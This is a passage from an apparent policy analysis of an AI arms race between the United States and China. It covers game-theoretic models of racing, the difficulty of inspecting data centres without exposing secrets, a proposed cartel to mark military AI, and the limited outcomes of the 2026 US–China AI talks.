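| 0 | 2 | 1 | 11% | Trust dilemma |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 33% | Trust dilemma |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 67% | Trust dilemma |
| 8.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | None is enough | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 10 | 12 | 11 | None is enough | Deadlock |

When d is above 8, racing is better even against a rival that is certain to hold back. When d is above 9, both leaders prefer the race to mutual restraint.

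A leader who accepts the whole argument will not have a d that large, because no contract or election is worth a serious risk of nuclear war or extinction. But a leader may accept only part of it. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer restraint, which is correct without domestic gains. With them, if mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, a d of just over 1 makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a d of just over 2 makes it Deadlock. Domestic gains therefore matter most when leaders doubt the danger.

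Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a cost because it could destroy the state's political system, but some leaders might see it as a benefit if they ended up with the power. For them, it would be an unusually strong domestic motive.

Companies also complicate the model. Katzke and Futerman treat a race as something a state decides to join, but an AI company's investors may reward it for building ever more capable systems even if the government has no plan for superintelligence. A rival country may not be able to distinguish this commercial development from a state effort to build superintelligence.

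### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Whatever the motives for arming, each side has to be able to check that the other is complying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret and the other wants to prevent it. The worried state can take costly action, such as war or a buildup of its own, or it can offer to settle their disputes. The state that might arm decides whether to accept the offer and whether to allow monitoring. It then decides in private whether to pay for an arms programme, which might fail. The worried state has some chance of detecting the programme, and a better chance if it has inspectors in the other state.

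In a deal, the state that might arm gives up the programme in return for better terms on the disputed issues. It will keep its promise if the risk of getting caught is high enough compared with what it could gain by cheating. Spies and satellites sometimes make that risk high enough, and if they don't, inspectors can. In the model, a deal is always possible if the inspectors learn nothing else of military value, however great the temptation to cheat.

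Inspectors usually do learn something else. Suppose they have to see 60 percent of a country's military sites to deter cheating, but after seeing 50 percent, the inspectors' government knows enough about the country's weaknesses to prefer attacking over keeping the deal. Then no amount of inspection works. If the country's secrets are mostly elsewhere, and an attack becomes tempting only at 80 percent, any level between 60 and 80 percent works.

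Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspecting it could have helped his enemies reach him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks were, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties needed no inspectors because spies could see the battleships.

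Their third case is the Cold War. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the later SALT talks succeeded once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. For the INF Treaty, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing details of permitted missiles.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The problem of inspections did not cause all of that spending, since the superpowers would have kept large forces even with perfect inspections.

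Coe and Vaynman also think domestic opposition to arms control is a serious obstacle only because of this problem. Hawks on one side demand inspections too intrusive for the other to accept. The Anglo-German naval race is hard to explain this way, because Tirpitz refused a limit that both sides could check without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that an arms programme is a cost to the state that pays for it. If the programme brings that state a domestic benefit larger than its cost, perfect inspections no longer guarantee a deal, because the rival may not be willing to offer enough to stop it.

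### What outsiders can see of a data centre

Large data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build. They also use a great deal of power and show up on satellite images, so Katzke and Futerman expect any superintelligence project to be hard to hide. Chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number smuggled into China differ by more than China's entire recorded stock.

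A satellite cannot show what a data centre is doing. The same chips might be training a new system, running a bank's customer service or analysing military images. Inspectors who could tell the difference might also see trade secrets, or learn enough to copy the AI systems.

A limit on the number of data centres would therefore be relatively easy to check, but hard to sell to companies and politicians at home, because it would cut into ordinary business and hurt everyone who profits from building. A limit on training superintelligence would be easier to sell because it would leave most of that business alone, but inspectors would have to see much more to verify it.

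Technical change could make the narrower limit harder to check. An AI system first learns from a huge body of text, which is called pre-training, and then improves at particular tasks through post-training. Qian cites an industry estimate that pre-training's share of the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training's share would rise from 5 to 55 percent. A treaty that counted only pre-training would then miss most training compute. Katzke and Futerman accept that their proposal would also be harder to enforce if companies learned to spread training across many sites.

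### A cartel of states and companies

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think that AI in general is in a "dead zone" for arms control. In earlier work, which Katzke and Futerman summarise, they asked whether outsiders can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply the technology has become part of the economy and the armed forces. AI's uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would need to look more closely, and AI is widespread, so they would see more secrets.

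Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be different. It would need unusually large data centres, and an unfinished system would not yet be part of the economy. They suggest keeping such projects away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. This might work for a secret government project like the one that built the atomic bomb, but it is less convincing for a company that develops its most advanced system in the same data centres it uses to serve customers.

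Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise, according to the editors of the Kreps and colleagues collection. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as separate hardware or digital marks that show what a system is for. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved systems and help with compliance costs, and because those that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

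The proposal accounts for companies owning most of the compute, but its incentives may be too weak. Government contracts are small compared with what the largest companies spend on data centres, so those companies would join mainly to avoid losing commercial customers. The governments would also have to agree on which companies to exclude, and Washington already excludes Chinese companies from much of the chip market.

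A government that wanted to cheat could also run military software on unmarked civilian systems. Marks are especially easy to remove from the models that Chinese companies release for anyone to modify. Separate hardware would be harder to fake, but an army that used it would lose much flexibility. If the cartel worked, it would make a later limit on military AI easier to check, but it would not by itself reduce the amount of compute, because companies could still build as many civilian data centres as they liked.

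### What the 2026 talks produced

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Qian, he wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed. Graylin estimates that the best Chinese models are two to three months behind. If so, American companies could stop for two to three months before China caught up, or work at half speed for four to six months. Slowing down for longer would require a deal with China. Amodei also wanted to keep the lead as large as possible, but the export controls that help do this give Beijing more reason to distrust an American offer.

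Other American technology leaders also called for a slowdown. When reporters asked for China's view, Guo neither accepted nor rejected the idea. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

Trump was more openly opposed. He had said that the United States was against "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.) When he met President Xi Jinping at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

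The two presidents did agree that their governments would keep talking. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said the countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Beijing called it the China–U.S. AI Dialogue and said the next exchange would be "in November". Both also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

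Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump announced that the two countries would develop "joint guardrails" but gave no details. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so the Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange.

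| When | What the two sides agreed or announced | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | None |
| November, Shenzhen | People to take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent | None |
| November, after the meeting | "Joint guardrails" at some later date, according to Trump | None announced |

The military understanding is also less firm than Bessent made it sound. VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, China's foreign ministry said the countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Bessent was describing an extension of Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump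 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

These agreements were easier to reach than a limit on compute because neither side had to give up much. A channel for reporting incidents, for example, doesn't take contracts from chipmakers or close data centres. A government in Deadlock could agree to all of them and keep building. The talks could still be useful. If the two sides regularly reported incidents and compared safety tests, they would learn how much each was willing to reveal, which they would need to know before designing inspections.

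Neither government slowed down in the meantime. The latest American rule on chip exports came out on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write the rule, although he had also helped set up the dialogue with China's vice premier, He Lifeng. The presidents were due to meet next in Miami in December. Neither was known to have offered to limit his country's compute if the other did the same.
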